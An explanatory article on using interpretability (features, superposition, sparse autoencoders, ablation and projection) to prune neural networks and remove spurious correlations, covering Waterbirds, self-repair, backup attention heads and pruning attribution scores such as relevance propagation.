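# Using learned features to prune neural networks and remove spurious correlations

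## Background: features, circuits and ways of removing them from a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and individual weights reveal little about them. Interpretability researchers try to recover these rules by finding out which properties of an input the network has learned to detect and which parts of the network detect them.

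Engineers could use such knowledge to make a network smaller or to correct it. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, which takes up more than 500 megabytes and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Somebody who needs only a few of its categories still has to store and run the whole network. As an example of correction, if a classifier recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them, and somebody knows which part of the network responds to water, they could try removing that part. Both uses involve removing something from a trained network, and the results depend a good deal on what exactly one removes.

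### Neurons, filters and attention heads

A network works in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, the layer's activations. In the simplest kind of layer, each number in the new list comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For neuron i with inputs xⱼ:

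aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

Image classifiers rely mostly on convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, such as five by five, that slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it detects the same pattern everywhere. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of neurons with layers of attention heads. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is, then copies a mixture of information from those tokens to the current position, weighted by relevance. Neurons, filters and heads are all units, the smallest parts that an engineer can delete whole.

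### Features and circuits

Some units, but not all, come close to representing a single thing. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found units that respond to curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. They give detailed evidence for the curve detectors. Images optimised to activate one of these neurons show curves. When they rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. They also set weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and got much the same behaviour.

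However, they treated the feature as the basic part, not the neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and they proposed that it corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which together mark a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction v in that space is a list of 512 coefficients that set how much each neuron contributes. If h is the list of activations, the dot product v·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) measures how far the activations point along v. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with one entry of 1 and zeros everywhere else.

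A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars uses features from the previous layer to respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The weights between those features and the car neuron form a small circuit that a person can understand.

Other neurons are harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a shared shape that might explain this and found none. The neuron responds to whiskers and, separately, to shiny bonnets. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The main explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural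 Networks* that polysemantic neurons appear even when no directions overlap, provided the directions do not line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are perpendicular, so each feature is perfectly readable, but both neurons respond to both features.

Deleting one neuron removes part of several features without fully removing any of them. The same problem applies to attention heads, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural parts of a network. This is a problem for engineering uses, because these are the parts that are easy to delete.

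### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first one in terms of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for a list of activations x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and together they form the SAE's dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) is the amount of feature i in this input. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is whatever the SAE does not reproduce.

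The dictionary is much longer than the list of activations. Marks and colleagues made it 64 times longer, which gives 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 activations per token at each layer. So many directions can be combined in endless ways to give x, and most of those combinations would be meaningless. Training therefore penalises both the size of the leftover ε(x) and the sum of the amounts fᵢ(x). The second penalty pushes nearly all the amounts to zero, so the SAE represents each input with few features. A person then tries to name a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. When Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons, the features scored significantly higher. The leftover still accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

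### Three ways to remove something

The oldest way is pruning, which deletes weights for good. In unstructured pruning an engineer picks individual weights, sets them to zero and keeps them there. If W is a layer's table of weights and M a table of the same shape containing ones and zeros, the pruned layer is

W′ = M ⊙ W

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Structured pruning deletes whole units. Removing neuron i strikes out row i of its own layer's table, which holds its incoming weights, and column i of the next layer's table, which holds its outgoing ones. Where neighbouring layers have 512 neurons each, one deleted neuron takes 1,024 weights and a bias with it.

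Structured pruning leaves smaller but otherwise ordinary tables, so any computer can benefit from it. Unstructured pruning leaves the tables the same shape, with gaps scattered through them. As *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) explains, this often saves computing time only with special hardware or software, and the computer must also store the position of every surviving weight. However, unstructured pruning generally loses less accuracy for each element removed, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). What to delete also depends on whether running time or memory is in short supply. Yeom and colleagues note that convolutional layers account for most of the running time, while fully connected layers account for most of the memory.

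Pruning is usually a loop, whatever kind of unit is being removed. The engineer runs the network on a set of inputs, called reference samples, and gives each unit an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributed to the output. The engineer then removes the lowest-scoring units and may fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights further. The loop repeats until the network is small enough or its accuracy has fallen too far.

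Ablation is a different operation. It switches a part off while the model runs, and the weights stay as they were. Researchers use it mostly as a test of a hypothesis about what a part does, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents it. To ablate an SAE feature, one subtracts that feature's contribution from the activations and lets the model carry on from there:

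x′ = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ

This is zero ablation. Mean ablation instead sets the feature to its average value f̄ᵢ, so that x′ = x − (fᵢ(x) − f̄ᵢ)vᵢ. Both methods leave the other features and the leftover ε(x) in place. Zero ablation has the advantage of changing nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive.

Projection needs no SAE, only a direction v of length 1 and a reference point m:

h′ = h − v(v·(h − m))

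The dot product measures how far the activations h lie from m along v, and the formula subtracts that much. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives v·h′ = v·m, so every input ends up with the same value along v and later layers can't use that direction to distinguish inputs. The formula leaves anything perpendicular to v unchanged. With two neurons, let v = (0.6, 0.8), m = (1, 2) and h = (5, 5). Then v·(h − m) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and h′ = (5 − 2.88, 5 − 3.84) = (2.12, 1.16), so removing one direction changes the activations of both neurons.

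Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used this formula to remove unwanted image features. They collected pictures with the unwanted feature and pictures without it, trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and took v from that classifier. For m they used the average activations of the pictures without the feature, so that the correction would hardly disturb clean pictures. Where the next step computes w·h + b, they also showed that the projection can disappear into its weights:

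w′ = (I − vvᵀ)w and b′ = b + (w·v)(v·m)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the first equation subtracts from w its component along v. The corrected model has the same number of weights as the original.

Of the three operations, only pruning makes a model smaller. Projection leaves its size unchanged, and ablating an SAE feature adds computation because the SAE must run beside the model to supply fᵢ(x). "Pruning" can also mean shortening a list of features. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) keep only the few features that matter for a task, because generating a written description of every feature requires too many resources, but the language model they study keeps all its weights.

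### Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but is not what the label means. A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Anders and colleagues call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on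 land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The table uses made-up numbers to show how a classifier might do on 10,000 pictures in these proportions.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7,600 | 7,524 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,900 | 1,881 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 400 | 320 | 80% |
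| Waterbird on land | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All pictures | 10,000 | 9,765 | 97.65% |

The model's average accuracy is close to 98 per cent, but it misclassifies most waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40 per cent. This group is so small that raising its accuracy from 40 to 90 per cent would add only 50 correct answers and raise the average by half a percentage point. A model that classified images by background alone would still average 95 per cent, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

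Real models behave similarly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an image classifier, on Waterbirds using standard training. It classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to distinguish blond hair from dark and the spurious attribute was gender, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1 per cent.

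To compute worst-group accuracy, someone must first identify the spurious attribute and label the test images with it, so the measure cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### Origins of the idea

Deleting parts of a network according to how much they matter is an older idea than reading features out of it. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), defined the relevance of a unit as the error the network makes without it minus the error it makes with it:

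ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Computing relevance exactly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative. They then removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process. They hoped this would improve performance and make the network easier to understand, since a network with few units might be simple enough to describe as a rule.

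One of their small experiments already showed the problem of spurious correlation. They gave a network four inputs, of which the first predicted the answer perfectly and the others correlated with it at 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Although the network needed only the first input, its learned weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. But the first input had a relevance score of 5.36, and the others scored close to zero. In another test, the task was to sort drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound from seven features, six of which correlated partly with the answer. In all 100 runs, their procedure cut the seven inputs down to two that were enough for the task. Random removal would have succeeded 9.5 per cent of the time.

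In a third experiment, the network had to learn a rule that covered fifteen of sixteen cases, plus one exception. One hidden unit learned to handle the rule (relevance score 1.49) and another the exception (0.17). Removing the second unit would leave a simpler network that gets fifteen cases right, which Mozer and Smolensky offered as an example of useful simplification. The result looks less reassuring today, because a waterbird on land is also an exception, and a score summed over all cases will rank the unit that handles the rare ones first for deletion.

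Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), applied similar reasoning to single weights. They took a network that read handwritten digits and used second derivatives to estimate how much deleting each of its 2,578 adjustable parameters would raise the error. They could delete about 1,500 of them, roughly 60 per cent, with almost no change in performance after retraining. They predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions but underestimated it after that, in part because the method adds up the effects of single deletions and ignores how they interact.

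Neither method required anyone to know what a unit or a weight stood for. *Zoom In* offered an account of this thirty years later. Olah and colleagues called their claims about features and circuits speculative, but they proposed a way to test them. A person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. An engineer who wants to remove a shortcut, or everything except one skill, relies on this kind of prediction.

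### What the practical hope depends on

Removing a feature requires finding it first. An SAE always returns a dictionary, whether or not its entries match anything the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the features.

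Removing a feature must also leave the others intact. Projection removes everything along v, including any component of another feature in that direction. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the strong assumption that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v. This assumption is false where superposition occurs.

The attribution scores used to choose what to remove depend on the reference samples. If the samples include no waterbirds on land, whatever recognises them will look useless. For shortcuts, scores are not enough, because whether a pattern counts as an artefact or a legitimate clue often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model, as Anders and colleagues observe. For example, a birdwatcher might reasonably treat open water as a clue.

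Finally, the change has to last through any later training. Pruned networks usually need some fine-tuning to recover their accuracy, often on the same data from which they learned the shortcut. If 95 per cent of the waterbirds in that data are still on water, fine-tuning encourages the network to use the background, as the original training did, and other units can learn the deleted unit's function.

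## Theory and ablation tests: can one feature be removed without harming others?

In a network with superposition, removing one feature can damage others. The extent of the damage depends on which features overlap and on how later layers respond to losing an input they normally receive.

### Why networks let features overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show the overlap directly. In each one, a list x of feature values passes through a shorter list h, and the network has to rebuild the original from it:

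h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the table W is the direction that stores feature i. The network reads feature i back by taking the dot product of h with that direction, adding a bias and applying the ReLU.

When the network had only two numbers to store five features in, how many it stored depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

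Overlap between features causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. If feature j is active and feature i is not, the readout for feature i still picks up Wᵢ·Wⱼ times the strength of feature j. When the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, this number is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. This kind of overlap therefore causes no interference while only one of the features is active, which is nearly always the case when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far any of this carries over to full-sized networks.

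### Three features in two neurons

Three equally rare and equally important features in two neurons form an equilateral triangle. Let their directions be

feature 1 = (1, 0)
feature 2 = (−1/2, √3/2) ≈ (−0.50, 0.87)
feature 3 = (−1/2, −√3/2) ≈ (−0.50, −0.87)

Each pair gives the activations of the first and second neurons, in that order. Every direction has length 1 and makes an angle of 120 degrees with the other two. The table shows what remains of each feature after three different removals.

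| Removal | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.50, −0.87) |
| Delete the first neuron | (0, 0) | (0, 0.87) | (0, −0.87) |
| Delete the second neuron | (1, 0) | (−0.50, 0) | (−0.50, 0) |
| Project out feature 2 | (0.75, 0.43) | (0, 0) | (−0.75, −0.43) |

Deleting the first neuron erases feature 1. Features 2 and 3 then point in exactly opposite directions, each with three quarters of its original squared length. This does little harm when feature 2 is active alone, because its readout falls from 1 to 0.75 and a later layer could correct that by multiplying by 4/3. When features 2 and 3 are both active at full strength, they cancel, and each readout falls from 0.5 to 0. Rare features are seldom active together, so a test that averages over ordinary inputs would show little of this loss.

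Deleting a neuron removes feature 1 completely only because that feature lies along a neuron. Most of feature 2 is in the second neuron, but deleting that neuron leaves a quarter of the feature's squared length. It also makes feature 2 identical to feature 3, so later layers cannot distinguish them. Removing feature 2 completely requires projecting out its direction, which combines both neurons. This also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two features and leaves them as exact opposites.

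In general, projecting out a direction takes cos²θ of the squared length of any feature at an angle θ to it. At 120 degrees that is a quarter, and at 84 degrees about one per cent. But small losses add up when many features overlap slightly with the one that goes. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, and it equals the total squared length that projecting out feature i would remove. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and removing it harms nothing else. In the triangle, D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. In a pair of opposites D = 1/2, and projecting out one feature destroys the other.

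Ablating an SAE feature can do better than projection because it subtracts only the amount of the feature that is present. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, so that h = (0.50, 0.87). Subtracting feature 2 gives (1, 0), which is feature 1 intact, whereas projection gives (0.75, 0.43). But the SAE has to estimate the amounts correctly. The three directions add up to zero, so all three features at equal strength produce the same activations as none, and no method could recover the amounts from h alone.

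Shortcuts raise a further difficulty because a spurious feature and the one that matters tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on features that always occurred together. The networks gave these features perpendicular directions if there was room, and placed them side by side if there wasn't. With even less capacity, the features merged into one direction that represented their sum. An engineer could therefore remove a bird classifier's water feature and keep its waterbird feature if the two had perpendicular directions, but not if they had merged.

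### How many features a network can compute

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this needs far more neurons than storage does. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a simple version of this task, in which the network takes m yes-or-no features and must compute m′ new ones, each true when two particular inputs are both true.

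Their lower bound rests on a theorem about any system whose behaviour depends on a string of parameters. Let 𝓕 be a finite set of distinct functions, and suppose that one architecture can compute every function F in the set when it has the right parameters P(F). Then, for almost all F in the set,

length of P(F) ≥ log₂|𝓕| bits

where |𝓕| is the number of functions. The proof treats the parameters as a message. A sender who wants to transmit one of |𝓕| possible messages picks the matching function and sends its parameters. The receiver runs the network on every input, works out which function it computes, and so recovers the message. If many of the parameter strings were shorter than log₂|𝓕| bits, the two of them would have compressed messages that nobody can compress.

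A second version of the theorem allows the network to be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, for any ε below one half. The count then includes only functions that differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs, so the receiver can still identify the right one.

To apply this, Adler and Shavit fix m′ pairs of inputs and count the m′! ways of assigning them to m′ output positions. The number of bits, log₂(m′!), grows like m′ log m′. For a million features, the bound is about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that is 2.3 million parameters, or one square table of roughly 1,520 by 1,520. If the network may err on 10 per cent of the inputs, the bound falls to about 14.5 million bits.

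With a fixed number of bits per parameter and n-by-n weight matrices, computing m′ features therefore takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing m′ features without computing them can take only on the order of log m′ neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit on computation, with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′(log m′)² parameters.

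The construction suggests what deleting a neuron does in a tightly packed network. When each input feeds only a few outputs, the construction assigns each output a small random set of neurons, called its code, and connects both of the output's inputs to every neuron in that set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU then let the signal through only if both inputs are active, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 but 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Ignoring constant factors, a network that computes a million features this way has codes of one or two dozen neurons, and each neuron belongs to about a thousand codes. Deleting one neuron would therefore slightly damage about a thousand features without removing any.

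The lower bound applies to yes-or-no features of which only two are active at once, and it counts the order of the outputs as part of the task. If the order doesn't matter, the guaranteed minimum drops to an amount proportional to m′, and then only for error rates below one eighth and for at most half of all possible pairs. The most important condition for compression is that the bound holds only for "almost all" functions. A trained network computes one particular function, which may be regular enough to have a much shorter description. Adler and Shavit sketch how the argument might extend to language models but do not attempt a proof.

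Under those conditions, the limit is on total bits, so it applies to every method of compression, including pruning, distillation and storing weights with fewer bits. A network already near the limit can't shrink further without losing features. Keeping half the features would then take about half the parameters but around 70 per cent of the neurons. Networks need not be near the limit. A toy model of the same problem in *Compressed Computation* (2025) did not approach it, because the design restricted the number of neurons but allowed plenty of parameters.

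### Removing units from trained networks

Early experiments on trained networks looked more encouraging than this theory might suggest. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off units in its 512-unit last convolutional layer by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they measured how well the network could still distinguish it from all the others, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They ranked the units on training pictures and took the final measurements on new ones.

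For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units switched off | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results for the other scenes were similar. Switching off the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

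This is good evidence that a few units can account for most of a layer's contribution to one narrow task, but weaker evidence that removing them leaves other tasks unharmed. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all scenes by 0.7 points. If every kind of scene was equally common in the test, ski resorts made up 0.27 per cent of it, so misclassifying all of them would explain less than half of the drop. The rest must come from other scenes, presumably ones with snow or mountains.

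The names of the units also need care. Bau and colleagues call one unit an airplane detector, and it distinguishes pictures of airplanes from other pictures fairly well. But the area it shares with the airplanes is only 9 per cent of the total area the two cover. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that such a match does not establish that a unit plays the role of the concept in the network's computation. The deletions do test the units' role, but in recognising ski resorts rather than snow.

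In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much removing the unit hurt the network's performance.

Early work on attention heads also suggested that many could be pruned. In 2019, Michel and colleagues showed that individual heads could be ablated without much loss of performance. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) summarises their work and that of Voita and colleagues from the same year as indicating that particular heads contribute disproportionately to performance. Later work has made it less safe to infer that many of the others can be pruned, because a head may seem dispensable either because it does very little or because something else takes over when it is removed.

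### Self-repair

In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, and the final step turns that total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Researchers can measure a part's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the right token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the part and let the later layers recompute. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also removes an input that later layers use.

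McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with what the same layer had produced for a different prompt (resample ablation). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. A later attention layer contributed more, and late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. An earlier explanation attributed such responses to dropout, a training method that switches parts of a network off at random, but this model was trained without it.

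Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several families of models, but it was incomplete and very noisy. The amount varied between heads and, for the same head, from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

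Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm and needs no backup. LayerNorm divides the model's running total by its overall size before the final step. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

Erasure is another mechanism. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A single ablation would therefore measure less than a third of the head's direct effect.

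Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be why Michel and colleagues could remove heads with so little loss in performance. They are less worried about its effect on the search for circuits, because a few parts matter far more than the rest and partial repair will not hide their importance. Borderline parts may still be wrongly included or left out, and so may any part whose removal the network almost fully compensates for.

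### Backups that look useless

On at least one well-studied task, a model can compensate almost fully for ablated components. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

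They also prove that this is a problem for a whole class of importance scores. In an intact model, a perfectly dormant backup head can have the same activations, derivatives and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so any score that depends only on these must rank the two equally. They address this by measuring each head's ablation effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows.

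Of the 141 heads other than the name movers, eight are known backups. The new ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads that did comparable damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. One drawback of the method is that someone has to identify the main heads first.

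Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true, and found that one or two neurons in each carried much of the verdict. Then they changed the signal from those neurons by degrees. A dose λ of 1 left the signal as it was, 0 removed the difference between true and false, and −1 reversed it. For 68 of the 81 later directions they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

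Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here ownᵣ is what direction r contributes independently of the main neurons, and γᵣ is how strongly it responds to them. In 52 of the 68 cases γᵣ was negative, so the direction worked against the main signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect).

On this account, a direction with negative γ always counteracts the main signal, but less strongly when the signal weakens. I see no conflict between this and dormant backups.

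A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model (λ = 1), where it looks irrelevant, and 0.5 after an ablation (λ = 0), where it looks like a backup. On the naming task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same law, all with negative γ.

The disagreement with Rushing and Nanda is sharper over LayerNorm, which Ahmad and colleagues found explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. Neither result refutes the other, because Rushing and Nanda measured direct effects on ordinary text, while Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects on true-or-false questions.

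Parts of a network also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For two outputs of equal length, this means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed the next layer's correction. An engineer who ablates something at one layer may therefore be removing content that the next layer would have partly cancelled. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern, so correction between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

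### Where theory and ablation agree

Theory can establish that removing a feature must harm others, and exactly how much, but only for a network whose features have already been specified. Ablation works on real networks, whose features aren't all known. If switching off a part changes nothing, the part may be irrelevant, another part may have taken over its function, or the test inputs may not include the cases that need it. A large effect is more informative, but it can also mislead, because ablation may feed later layers activations that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason.

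Theory and ablation tests both provide evidence against removing features by removing single neurons. In Adler and Shavit's construction, one neuron is used for about a thousand features. In trained networks, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that skills were entangled and spread over many neurons. Mishra found that the effects of single neurons were too small to measure and cancelled out within groups. In one exception, when Ahmad and colleagues set the one or two main neurons to the values those neurons take on the opposite statement, the models' true-or-false signal fell by just over half.

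The combined effect of several removals also isn't the sum of their separate effects, in theory or in practice. In the triangle, projecting out feature 2 removes a quarter of feature 3's squared length. Features 1 and 3 are then opposites, so projecting out what remains of feature 1 removes the other three quarters. The name movers and their backups show the same pattern for a different reason, because the second removal takes away a substitute. Interactions between deletions also made Le Cun and colleagues' predictions less accurate in 1989.

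A pruning method will miss these interactions if it scores every part once, in the intact network, and then deletes all the low-scoring parts together. Recomputing the scores after each round helps, because a backup's score rises once the main part is removed. But a dormant backup starts with a lower score than the main part, so pruning will usually remove the backup first, with no visible change in performance.

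Self-repair helps when the goal is a smaller network, but it makes shortcuts harder to remove. If copying names had been an unwanted behaviour, deleting the three main heads would have left almost nine tenths of it in place. Further training may add to the problem. In an initial investigation, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one name mover while a model was fine-tuned on the naming task, and self-repair for that head increased. After deleting the parts behind a shortcut, an engineer therefore has to test the behaviour itself on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and test it again after any fine-tuning.

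## Pruning benchmarks: do explanation-based scores choose better what to remove?

Pruning methods differ mainly in how they compute the attribution scores used to choose what to remove. Older scores use the weights themselves or the slope of the network's error. Newer ones come from explanation methods, which researchers first built to show which parts of an input led to a particular decision. If those explanations are right, they should also be a good guide to which parts of a network can be removed.

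### The rival scores

The simplest score is the size of a weight, |w|. It needs no data and almost no computation, but a large weight has no effect if its input is always zero.

Other scores estimate how much the error would rise after a deletion. Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and let g be its gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast L changes with each weight. If the weights change by δ, then

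ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the table of second derivatives. Deleting weight k alone means δₖ = −wₖ, so only one entry of H matters. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first term, because training stops where the slope is close to zero. That leaves the second-order score

½ Hₖₖ wₖ²

The first-order Taylor score keeps the other term:

|gₖ wₖ|

For a whole neuron or filter, its activation and the slope with respect to that activation replace wₖ and gₖ. The slope is still useful after training because only its average over the training data is near zero. Single examples still have positive or negative slopes, and taking absolute values before averaging stops them from cancelling.

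Wanda, a score that Sun and colleagues devised in 2023 for language models, needs no slopes. For the weight wᵢⱼ from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, it is

|wᵢⱼ| · ‖xᵢ‖

where xᵢ lists the activations of neuron i over all the reference samples and ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of that list. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is usually strong. The score ignores what later layers do with the result.

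### How relevance propagation works

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It assigns a relevance of 1 to the output for the correct class, then divides that relevance among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the input. The version that Yeom and colleagues used for pruning is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ ] Rⱼ

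Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the layer above, and ⁺ sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose three neurons with activations 4, 1 and 2 feed into two neurons, A and B, which have relevances of 0.8 and 0.2. Each of the three neurons contributes its activation times the connecting weight to A and to B.

| Neuron | Weights to A, B | Contributions to A, B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total |
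|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.5, 1.5 | −1, 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The positive contributions to A are 2 and 2, so neurons 1 and 2 each get half of A's 0.8. The contributions to B are 1 and 3, so neuron 1 gets a quarter of B's 0.2 and neuron 3 gets the rest. The totals add up to 1 again.

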